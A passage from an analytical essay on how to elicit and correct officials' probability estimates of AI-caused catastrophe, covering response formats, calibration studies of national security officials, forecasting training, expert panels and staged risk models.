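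Response forms can also distort low estimates further. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes a survey that asked people in Scotland about avalanche risk using a slider that took only whole numbers, and it acknowledges that a slider may make low answers harder to give. On such a slider, an official who believes the probability is 0.1% has to choose between 0% and 1%, which is ten times too high. Most people would choose 1%. A list of ranges can also be too coarse. Most respondents to the national security survey chose "less than 1%" for human extinction, which covers both 1 in 101 and 1 in 30 million.

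People who answer 50% may have no idea whether the event will happen, and often don't mean that it is as likely as a coin landing heads. A few such answers can badly distort the mean. If 90 officials say 0.1% and 10 say 50%, the mean is about 5%, though the median is still 0.1%.

Some textbook alternatives are no easier, even for people who know their subject. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from doctors who treat oesophageal cancer. The doctors felt uncomfortable with a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1, and seemed to space their marks to look neat. They struggled to picture a hundred patients with particular features because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Officials would surely find it no easier to picture a hundred releases of the same AI model. Choices between lotteries, like the urn of red balls used earlier to define a subjective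 probability, involved situations that the doctors found hard to imagine or unethical.

### Response formats for rare events

Comparison events give the respondent something to measure against. Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, who first guessed that a person's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. He added that nobody yet knew whether such examples help on average. Success with stings would also be only modest evidence that the method works for AI catastrophes, which, unlike stings, have no base rate. Since some respondents copy the lowest example, the list should cover the whole range of probabilities evenly, and different officials should see different lists.

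Officials may find log-odds awkward. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a simpler logarithmic scale, −log₁₀(p), on which a certain event scores 0 and each extra point makes an event ten times less likely. Having one's birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, being struck by lightning within a year 5.4 and winning the Powerball jackpot 8.1. The graduates' two medians for AI extinction become 1.7 and 7.5, which makes the large gap between them easy to see.

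The "1 in X" format does much the same in more familiar terms, but it changes how large a risk feels. In experiments reported in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, the same risk seemed about 30 points greater to readers as "1 in x" than as a percentage. The smallest risk in that comparison was 0.1%, and the gap may narrow below it. This effect may partly explain the graduates' second answer, because if 1 in 1,000 sounds alarming, someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" has to choose a much bigger X. It is also a reason to show officials both formats before they confirm an answer, since a colleague may later read the number in the other format.

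Bounds-first questions ask the official whether the probability is above 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, or lower, and then ask her to narrow it down within that band. A fuller version for panels also asks for a best guess and a statement of confidence in the interval. Asking for bounds should stop her from settling on the first round number she thinks of, though the choice of bands can also act as an anchor. From a form with ten bands below 1% and one above 50%, she can infer that the designer expects a low probability.

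With a quantile question, the researcher fixes the probability and the respondent supplies the quantity, such as a death toll from AI by 2050 that she is 95% sure will not be exceeded. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared this with the usual format, asking for probabilities, among 1,147 people recruited online. Respondents forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. They answered two sets of questions at the start and again at the end in the other format. The correlation between a person's accuracy on the two sets was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with probabilities, so quantile answers better identify people with forecasting skill.

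That result concerns consistency and doesn't show that quantile forecasts are more accurate. Some respondents also gave quantiles in an impossible order, as about one in six did in the national security survey. Quantiles can also miss a catastrophe. The highest quantile Zhu and colleagues asked for was 95%, and an official who sees a 2% chance of 10 million deaths could truthfully give a 95% figure of a few hundred deaths. The question would have to go up to 99% or 99.9%, which would again require her to judge the small probabilities she had trouble with.

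### One question rewritten

An official with a new model on her desk might be asked, "How likely is this model to cause a catastrophe?" A usable version would be:

> Suppose the developer releases this model to the public on 1 February 2027. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2029, an event kills at least 1,000 people and an independent inquiry concludes that it would probably not have happened without this model?

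She then answers again for a release on 1 August 2027. The threshold counts only deaths, and it is low enough that there would be survivors to score the forecast. The inquiry's test determines which deaths count as caused by the model, although officials would need to name the inquiry in advance. For each date, she picks a band, fills in "1 in X" and sees the percentage next to comparison events ranging from a coin toss to a lottery jackpot. Half of her colleagues could start with the percentage instead, and comparing the two groups would show how much the format affects officials' answers.

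Suppose she answers 1 in 2,000 for the February release and 1 in 2,500 for August, a reduction of 1 in 10,000. The August release leaves the model in public hands for 29 months of the period instead of 35. If the risk is the same every month, the shorter exposure accounts for about six-sevenths of the reduction. Whoever runs the elicitation should ask her what she expects the developer to fix in the extra six months before release.

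## How well calibrated officials are and what training changes

Even a well-worded question can elicit an inaccurate probability, because the official's belief may be wrong. The best evidence on this comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), which reports 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

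### Overconfidence among 1,894 officials

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 19 groups of officials studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and two similar institutions in Canada and Norway. Serving military officers made up 73% of them, and the civilians came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. Friedman didn't choose them for any role in AI policy, and his questions covered military, economic and political affairs. Every group told him that feedback on their probability judgements was new to them, and the same is probably true of officials who decide on AI.

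The colleges made the survey part of their courses, and in most groups more than 90% of students took part. Friedman's results therefore depend much less on who chose to respond than the Institute for Security and Technology's survey results do.

Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so that Friedman could give immediate feedback. He also collected 2,546 forecasts on questions such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, although those questions may have been harder.

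The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. If someone says 90% for statements that are true 57% of the time, her average penalty is (0.9 − 0.57)² + 0.57 × 0.43, or 0.354. Saying 57% would eliminate the first term and reduce the penalty to 0.245. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. They did know something, since the statements they put at 90% were true almost twice as often as those they put at 10%, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

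A career in national security doesn't seem to have improved officials' calibration much. Of the statements that officials judged 95% likely to be true, 62% were true, compared with 55% for members of the public recruited online to take the same survey as one War College class. The figure was 85% for volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that identified the superforecasters, though they answered different questions and had longer to think.

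Friedman stresses that he measured intuition, because the officials answered quickly and he told them not to look anything up. Officials would give a decision on an AI release more thought, but perhaps less than one would hope. He notes that it would be highly unusual for the most senior national security officials to work through the structured methods their own analysts use.

He also found that people tend to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they are given is true. For 280 questions, he randomly gave half the officials one version and half its opposite. For example, one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across all the questions they added up to 110%, and 244 of the 280 pairs came to more than 100%.

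The excess is about five percentage points for each version of the question, which hardly matters for an event near 50% but would be about five times the size of a 1% catastrophe estimate. Nobody knows whether the excess stays that large near zero. An organiser could find out by asking half of a group how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe and the other half how likely it is not to. The same bias could make officials too reassured if a briefing only asks them how likely the safeguards are to work.

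### Canadian analysts erred the other way

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts written between 2005 and 2011 by the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Always quoting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

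The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence. They matched the outcomes much better after Mandel and Barnes made them more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90% and 10% to 0%. Mandel and Barnes had excluded forecasts worded too vaguely to give a clear probability or a clear outcome. Counting those with unclear probabilities as 50% guesses, or giving partial credit to those with unclear outcomes, raised the Brier score only to between 0.09 and 0.10.

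The two results are compatible because the people and the work were so different. The Canadian forecasts came from 15 specialists, normally with postgraduate degrees, who wrote about countries they followed for a living. They consulted colleagues, and a manager reviewed each forecast and had the final say. They also chose what to forecast, while Friedman's officials had to answer his questions in one sitting, on subjects from refugee numbers to oil exports.

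Difficulty probably explains part of the gap. People are usually overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain their result, because the analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts. The analysts were also more underconfident on the forecasts that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts hedged because they had to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and clients. That is plausible, but no forecasts were randomly exempted from review, so the study can't show how much review contributed.

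An official deciding on an AI release may fall anywhere between these groups. Her first guess is likely to resemble those of Friedman's officials, whereas a memo that three colleagues have criticised may be too cautious. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, observe that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know what biases they have. An office that has never scored its forecasts can't tell whether to make them more or less extreme.

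### Trials of training

Friedman tested a simple remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading an explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier groups had been, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The officials who read it scored 0.274 and the others 0.291, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was similar for military and civilian officials.

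This is the only training experiment here that used officials, and its result is encouraging given that the training took two minutes. But the trained officials still did worse than someone who answered 50% throughout. Their answers were on average 23 percentage points from 50%, compared with 28 in the other group, and Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to this added caution. An organiser could get much of the same benefit without training by moving everyone's answers towards 50%. The officials answered immediately after reading the briefing, so the effect may have worn off by the next day. Friedman calls for repeated surveys to find out.

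The Good Judgment Project gave a fuller course, lasting up to an hour, to randomly selected participants in the four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The rest did not take the course. Participants were volunteers from professional societies, alumni groups and blogs, and about two-thirds of those in the later years had a graduate degree.

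The course taught people to start from a base rate, meaning how often an event occurred in a comparison class of similar past cases. It also covered averaging several estimates, using simple statistical models, revising a forecast when news arrives, and common errors such as overconfidence. Later versions added political analysis, such as identifying the key players and their incentives.

In the four seasons, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those of the untrained, and the lead lasted through each nine-month season. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, from fp21, cites tournament results in which untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and trained ones 41%. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that the course improved resolution as well as calibration,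 so the trained forecasters were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, whereas Friedman's briefing only made people more cautious. An official who has to pick out the dangerous release needs that ability more than general caution.

The largest reported effect comes from a later programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which people forecast with the help of statistical models. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, recruited 547 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some took about 30 minutes of cartoon training on probability and how far to trust the models. The others read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. The trained group's forecasts were better by 0.56 standard deviations, a difference that time spent on the subject alone can't explain. If scores follow a bell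 curve, the average trained forecaster would beat about 71% of the untrained ones. An animated version of the training also worked better than a static one.

A reanalysis of the Good Judgment Project's data casts doubt on how general these gains are. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 214 people assigned to training with 199 who were not, all of them new to the tournament in its second, third or fourth season. Trained newcomers did better in the second season by 0.34 standard deviations, but a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Over all three seasons, the difference was 0.01.

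With groups of this size, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations either way, so a small benefit is still possible. The project's original gains were larger, at about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. Tetlock, whose team designed the course, co-wrote the reanalysis, so hostility is an unlikely explanation for the result.

Differences in the sample may explain the discrepancy. The original analysis included returning forecasters and left out anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer in a season. Perhaps training helps only people who keep practising. The course may also have put off some weaker forecasters, in which case the trained group would have scored better partly because those people had left. I would give the newcomers' result more weight for officials, since a deputy secretary who takes an hour's course before her first AI decision is also a newcomer.

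The course led newcomers to write longer explanations of their forecasts (42.5 words on average instead of 29), with more statistical reasoning and more facts. This could mislead anyone who judges a training programme by its graduates' memos. Karvetski and colleagues found that readers strongly favoured longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast.

### Correcting a 1% estimate

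If officials are overconfident in a regular way, an analyst might try to correct their answers with a formula instead of retraining them. The simplest one is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds(true) = a + b × log-odds(stated)

Friedman's two main results are enough to fit the equation observed log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds. Statements that officials rated 90% likely (log-odds 2.197) were true 57% of the time (0.282), and those they rated 10% likely (−2.197) were true 32% of the time (−0.754). Solving the two equations gives a = −0.236 and b = 0.236. (The matching size is a coincidence.) This value of b means that officials' answers should be only about a quarter as far apart, in log-odds, as they are.

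If an official gives a 1% chance that a new model causes a catastrophe killing at least 1,000 people, the log-odds of that estimate are −4.595. The corrected log-odds are −0.236 + 0.236 × (−4.595) = −1.32, which is a probability of about 21%.

| Stated probability | Share true in Friedman's data | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 62% | 61% |
| 90% | 57% | 57% (used to fit the line) |
| 80% | 55% | 52% |
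| 10% | 32% | 32% (used to fit the line) |
| 1% | not given | 21% |
| 0.1% | not given | 13% |
| 1 in 300,000 | not given | 4% |

The line also comes close to the results for 80% and 95%, which were not used to fit it. It may be about right for a stated 1% on questions like Friedman's, because officials who answered 0% or 100% were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Statements that some officials called a "remote chance" came true less often, 12% of the time. The last row shows how the formula fails for rare events. The lifetime chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, but if an official correctly gives that figure, the formula changes her answer to 4%, which is nearly 12,000 times too high.

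The formula pulls every answer towards 42%. This works on Friedman's survey because someone who knew nothing about a typical statement should have answered close to 50%. In the paired questions, for instance, one version was true and the other false. Extreme answers to these questions often reflected a mistaken conviction, so moving them towards the middle helped. But someone who knows nothing about a particular rare event should start from its base rate, which may be thousands of times lower than 42%.

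Changing the centre of the formula can reverse the correction. Suppose, for illustration, that the base rate for such a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, with log-odds of −9.21. If officials' impressions deserve the same weight as before, the corrected value is −9.21 + 0.236 × (−4.595 + 9.21) = −8.12, or about 1 in 3,400. The official's 1%, which was too low under the first formula, is now about 30 times too high. Nobody has measured b for rare events or knows the base rate for AI catastrophes.

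The Canadian correction, in which Mandel and Barnes multiplied log-odds by 2.2, is no safer. It would turn the same 1% into about 1 in 25,000, and their simplified version rounds a 10% risk down to zero. They warn other organisations not to make forecasts more extreme without first studying their own forecasting record.

A bad correction can also distort the case for delay. The official in the earlier example put the risk at 1 in 2,000 for a February release and 1 in 2,500 for an August release, a reduction of 1 in 10,000. A correction based on Friedman's two points would change her estimates to 11.6% and 11.1%, so delay would seem to reduce the risk by about 1 in 190, which is 53 times as much. She might then hold back a model because of a correction derived from errors in answers about defence budgets.

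Friedman's practical advice is to treat unlikely outcomes as closer to 40% than to 10%. An official who has just read his briefing could easily apply it to a catastrophe, though Friedman doesn't propose using his data this way. If she was about to say 0.1% but says 5% instead, her estimate has risen fiftyfold without any new evidence about AI.

### What training for rare events would need

Training for catastrophe estimates would have to teach officials to start from a base rate and depart from it only as far as the evidence justifies. The Good Judgment Project's results give this some support. In the final season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who reported using comparison classes tended to be more accurate. The training's political material showed no such link. These are correlations, and better forecasters may have been more inclined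 to look for comparisons.

No comparison class is obviously correct for an AI release, so officials should practise with several. Before giving her own number, an official could write down one estimate based on earlier AI releases, one based on accidents with other hazardous technologies and one based on deliberate attacks of the kind the model might assist. If the three estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50,000, she has learned that the choice of class matters more than any small adjustment later. She would also have to say how the new model differs from the past cases.

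Giving officials feedback on small probabilities is the harder part of training, because testing those estimates takes many events. If an official gives 1% to 300 separate events and none happens, she has fairly good evidence that 1% was too high, since that result would have only a 5% chance if she were right. She would need about 30,000 events for equally good evidence about estimates of 1 in 10,000. Friedman's study used only a few hundred different questions. Pooling officials' answers doesn't help, because a thousand people who answer the same question still learn from only one outcome.

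She would also learn very little from her Brier score. If she says 1% for events that happen once in a thousand times, her estimates are ten times too high, but her score is on average only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, worse per question than if she had said 0.1%. That is about a two-hundredth of the improvement from Friedman's briefing.

A more practical method is to have officials estimate risks whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or insect stings, and score the gap between the estimate and the known rate in log-odds. An official who says 1 in 1,000 when the rate is 1 in 50,000 is off by 3.9, and can learn this within seconds. Friedman found similar biases on facts and forecasts, which is some reason to think that practice on factual questions could also help with forecasts. The practice set should include both risks that people underestimate and risks they overestimate,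 or officials will just learn to lower every estimate.

An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly assign officials to Friedman's two-minute briefing, an hour of practice with known small risks, or neither, and test them a month later on rare events that none of them had practised. If the briefing made their answers worse and the practice made them better, organisers would know to use the practice before asking about a catastrophe. They still would not know whether it improves estimates of AI catastrophe, which, unlike the risks in the test, has no known frequency.

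## Panels that estimate a catastrophe step by step

An official who has practised on known risks still has to judge an event that has never happened. Organisers can make this easier by putting her on a structured panel, whose members estimate privately, compare their reasons and then estimate again. They can also split the catastrophe into stages, such as getting past an AI model's safeguards or carrying out an attack, and ask about one stage at a time.

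### Four kinds of panel

The IDEA protocol is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Panel members first read the same briefing and give private estimates. A facilitator then shows everyone the estimates, and the members discuss why the estimates differ. The discussion is meant to find misread questions and share evidence that only some members had, so they don't have to agree. Each member then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these using a rule chosen in advance.

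IDEA also uses the fuller, four-step version of the bounds-first question. Suppose the panel wants to know how many days a blackout would last after a cyberattack. Each member gives:

1. the lowest plausible number of days
2. the highest plausible number of days
3. her best guess
4. her confidence, as a percentage, that the true number lies between the first two answers

Since members choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator has to rescale their ranges to a common level, such as 80%, before comparing them. Suppose a member's range is 2 to 10 days, her best guess is 5 days, and she is 60% confident in the range. The usual formula multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives an 80% range of 1 day to about 11.7 days.

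This formula can fail for small probabilities. If her best guess is 0.1%, her range is 0.01% to 1% and her confidence is 50%, the lower end of her 80% range is below zero. Rescaling in log-odds avoids this and gives a range of 0.0025% to 3.9%. The fourth question is also harder to interpret when she is estimating the probability of a single event, because nobody will ever observe the "true" probability of a blackout the way they can count the days it lasted.

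In a classic Delphi study, a method that RAND Corporation researchers developed in the 1950s, members revise their estimates anonymously and never meet. This protects junior members from pressure by senior ones, but it also prevents members from cross-examining each other. In the Sheffield method, members also start with private estimates, but they then meet and agree on one set of probabilities that an impartial observer would hold after hearing the whole discussion. This gives an official a single answer and the reasons for it, but the method is also the most vulnerable to a dominant member.

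The mathematician Roger Cooke's method tests experts with questions from their own field to which the facilitator knows the answers. It gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they should, and it may give poor performers no weight. Nobody can write test questions about past AI catastrophes, but an organiser could ask how long power companies took to recover from past attacks. She might find it harder to tell a senior official that his estimates will not count.

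Studies of specialists support these methods for ordinary quantities. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four-step question on 79 specialists in public health and ecology. The specialists' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, so they were still overconfident. Two of the three studies compared this question with one that fixes the confidence level in advance. The four-step version reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from almost zero to 1.2.

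In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people with varying expertise forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested Cooke's method, which weights experts by their scores on test questions. They reanalysed 33 professional studies, holding back some test questions to check the results, and the method beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies. These results don't show that a panel of officials can tell a risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 20,000.

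### Multiplying four stages

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how to combine a panel with a staged model. They divide a risk until a specialist can judge each stage, but stop before the stages become so narrow that panel members imagine different mechanisms. If every stage has to succeed, the probability of the whole path is the product of the stage probabilities, provided members judge each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened.

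The earlier example asked whether a model released on 1 February 2027 would lead to an event that kills at least 1,000 people by the end of 2029. One path is an attack on a regional electricity grid. The probabilities here are invented:

| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get past the model's safeguards and use it to plan an attack on the grid | 20% | 1 in 5 |
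| The model gives them a way into the control systems that they would not have found without it | 5% | 1 in 100 |
| They cause a long blackout before the operators can stop them | 25% | 1 in 400 |
| At least 1,000 people die despite the emergency response | 20% | 1 in 2,000 |

The official in the earlier example also gave 1 in 2,000, but the panel can now see what that figure depends on. Suppose a delay until August would lower the probability of the first stage from 20% to 16%. The total would fall to 1 in 2,500, and the panel would only have to compare 20% with 16%, which is much easier than comparing 1 in 2,000 with 1 in 2,500.

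Small errors compound, however. If every stage estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true probabilities are 30%, 7.5%, 37.5% and 30%, and the overall probability is 1 in 395. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the overall probability is about 1 in 10,000. These two results differ by a factor of more than 25, though none of the individual errors would look large in a meeting.

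Unrelated errors in the estimates for different stages partly cancel out. If the typical error at each stage is a factor of 1.5, the typical error in the product of four stages is a factor of about 2.25. But a bias that affects every stage in the same direction doesn't cancel. The NATO officials in Friedman's study overestimated the chance that a given statement was true by about five percentage points. Adding five points to each stage in the table raises the final probability to about 1 in 530, nearly four times the original figure.

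Dependence between stages is harder to correct. Suppose tests can't show whether the new model is strong or weak, and each is equally likely. The first three stages have probabilities of 36%, 9% and 45% if it is strong, and 4%, 1% and 5% if it is weak. The averages are still 20%, 5% and 25%, but the overall probability is now about 1 in 685. Almost all the risk comes from the case where the model is strong, because all three stages are then more likely at once.

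A member could get this right by accounting for the earlier stages. Attackers who have completed the first stage probably have the strong model, so she should answer 8.2% for the second stage instead of 5%, and about 45% for the third instead of 25%. Few people would make that adjustment without help, so a facilitator can ask the panel to estimate every stage twice, once for a strong model and once for a weak one, and then average the two overall estimates.

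*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the objections that 22 experts raised at a workshop on risk modelling. One was that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling these links is laborious because four stages form 6 pairs and ten stages form 45. Malcolm Murray, who led the work on the staged method, co-wrote the paper, so some of this criticism comes from people who build such models.

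The participants also objected that the models cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, so their totals may be lower bounds. Suppose there are ten other paths to 1,000 deaths, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. If these paths and the attack on the grid are all independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing, or about 1 in 400. That is five times the risk from the grid attack alone. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a model should normally include a term for unlisted paths, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

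Omissions can also make the total too high. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Murray works, built cyberattack models on the assumption that attackers have full access to the AI system, and left out new defences. An official can't treat such a total as a lower bound without checking both for omissions that would raise it and for omissions that would lower it.

Adding more stages to fill these gaps may not help. The workshop's participants warned that detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the evidence for each number is poor. They put more trust in conclusions that hold across several different models, such as which precaution reduces the risk most. In the grid example, a delay that cuts the probability of the first stage by a fifth also cuts the risk on that path by a fifth, whatever the other three numbers are. But the absolute reduction depends on those numbers. The delay removes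 a risk of 1 in 2,000 if the path's total probability is 1 in 400, but only 1 in 50,000 if the total is 1 in 10,000.

### Nine specialists and a ransomware attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each of their models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to split the probability of success into stages. They first estimated the risk without AI, largely from records of past attacks, and then asked how AI would change each factor.

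They described the AI's ability by its scores on two benchmarks: Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws). The experts estimated each factor on the assumption that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve. Their answers form a table, so an official who knew a future model's scores could look up the estimates without reconvening the panel. However, AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, and a hacking score is a poor measure of skills such as negotiating a ransom.

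Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. Experts simulated by a language model supplied the estimates for the other eight. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each specialist had to answer 50 four-part questions, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, and give reasons. They then had to repeat the process after an online discussion led by superforecasters. A single model can take up to a month of part-time work, and few deputy secretaries have that much time.

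The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probabilities of individual stages. Their disagreement about quantities grew when they assumed a more capable AI. Some expected AI to bring new criminals into ransomware. Others argued that money and reputation are the main barriers to entry, and pointed out that one gang had demanded a one-bitcoin deposit from its partners. The panel also disagreed sharply over whether AI that is good at hacking would make victims more likely to pay.

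A specialist whose best guess is far from everyone else's can give a wider range to allow for the possibility that she is wrong. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between each specialist's distance from the group's mean and the width of her range. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some specialists barely adjusted. One gave an estimate of a third of the figure without AI, which she had apparently ignored, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. An organiser should expect at least as many mistakes from officials.

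The panel's estimates implied that total damage rises steadily as AI becomes more capable. The mean of the combined estimates was higher than at least three-quarters of the distribution, because a small share of very high values raised it. An official who receives only the mean therefore gets a number that depends heavily on the most extreme scenarios.

Seven of the nine models showed more risk with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The ransomware model also deals with harm far smaller than a catastrophe, since the typical ransom is about $100,000. Police and security companies have years of records on ransomware to base estimates on, while a panel on mass-casualty attacks would have far less evidence.

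Nobody can yet check such a model's total against outcomes, but some of its parts can be tested. In one small trial, Murray and colleagues deliberately replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a draft model with false ones, and their reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert working in a field he knew well. The workshop's participants suggested comparing individual stages with experiments, such as trials that measure how much better novice hackers do with AI. Such a trial could check the second stage of the grid example but not the fourth.

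### A panel of 272 without stages

In the Delphi study described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 AI risk specialists estimated the harm from each kind of risk directly, without a model of how it would come about. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming extra precautions and once without them. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's answers and the anonymous reasons other specialists gave.

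| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, current practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Estimates for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, stayed above 5% even with precautions. The five-box format may have inflated these figures, as it may have in the survey of AI researchers. A staged model would have required the experts to say how toxic content could kill a million people or do comparable damage, and some might then have lowered their estimates.

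The published results give the experts' final answers but not how much those answers changed between rounds. Little change would be weak evidence of settled views, because the survey form was pre-filled with each person's previous answers and leaving them alone took no effort. About a fifth of the experts dropped out before the end, which could account for some of any change in the average.

The comparison between the two scenarios is the most useful part for an official, but she can't tell from it which precautions to take. The researchers kept the description of the precautions short to avoid influencing the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing system.

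### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed for finding the events that would most change a forecast. The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answers.

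The stages in a risk model are steps towards the catastrophe, but these events can also be just warning signs. Suppose an official gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and a particular warning sign a 20% chance, and would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 4% if the sign appeared. Her estimate if it doesn't appear must then be 0.25%, because 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%. If she says she would stay at 1% without the sign, her answers are inconsistent and the facilitator can ask her to revise them.

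The value of a question depends on how much its answer is expected to change the forecast. Asking about an event that would raise the official's estimate from 1% to 50% may tell her little if the event has only a 0.1% chance of happening, even though it sounds far more important than an event that would raise her estimate to 4%. The event almost certainly won't happen, and her estimate will then fall only to 0.95%.

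Eight superforecasters rated the questions by estimating how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that will have answers by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.025).

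The best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. Even so, the superforecasters didn't expect any single event to come close to settling the matter. The eight raters were also sceptical about AI risk. They were predicting how they would change their minds, and people may make such predictions badly. The researchers can start checking those predictions in 2030.

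For an official considering a delay, the method is mainly useful for showing which evidence to look for in the meantime. In this small sample, both experts and superforecasters valued questions about concrete harm, but the experts put more weight on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human goals. An official could therefore ask both groups what result from six more months of testing would change their estimates. If neither can name one, she shouldn't count on learning much from the delay.

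### Where officials' knowledge counts

Officials have little to add on the second stage of the grid example, which depends on what the AI model can do and how the grid's control systems work. But they may know more than the engineers about the fourth stage. Someone who has managed emergencies knows how long it takes to move generators to hospitals, and whether two agencies would spend the first day disputing who is in charge. Government knowledge also matters for parts of the other stages, such as how many groups want to carry out such an attack and how often the authorities stop them.

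The superforecasters' most informative question also depended partly on whether the response to large-scale deaths would be effective. Yet only 12 of the 272 experts in the Delphi study said they worked for a government. Officials can be wrong about their own institutions too, and one who wrote the emergency plan has a reason to think it will work. The facilitator should ask what happened in past emergencies before asking for a probability.

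Jackson and colleagues note that few people understand both AI and the field under threat. Giving the technical stages to engineers and the rest to officials would reduce the need for such people, but officials can't judge whether 1,000 people would die until they know what kind of blackout the engineers have in mind. Murray and colleagues keep the same group for the whole model because estimating one part helps with the others. A reasonable compromise is to have everyone estimate each stage after the best-informed members explain it, and to report the engineers' and officials' answers separately.

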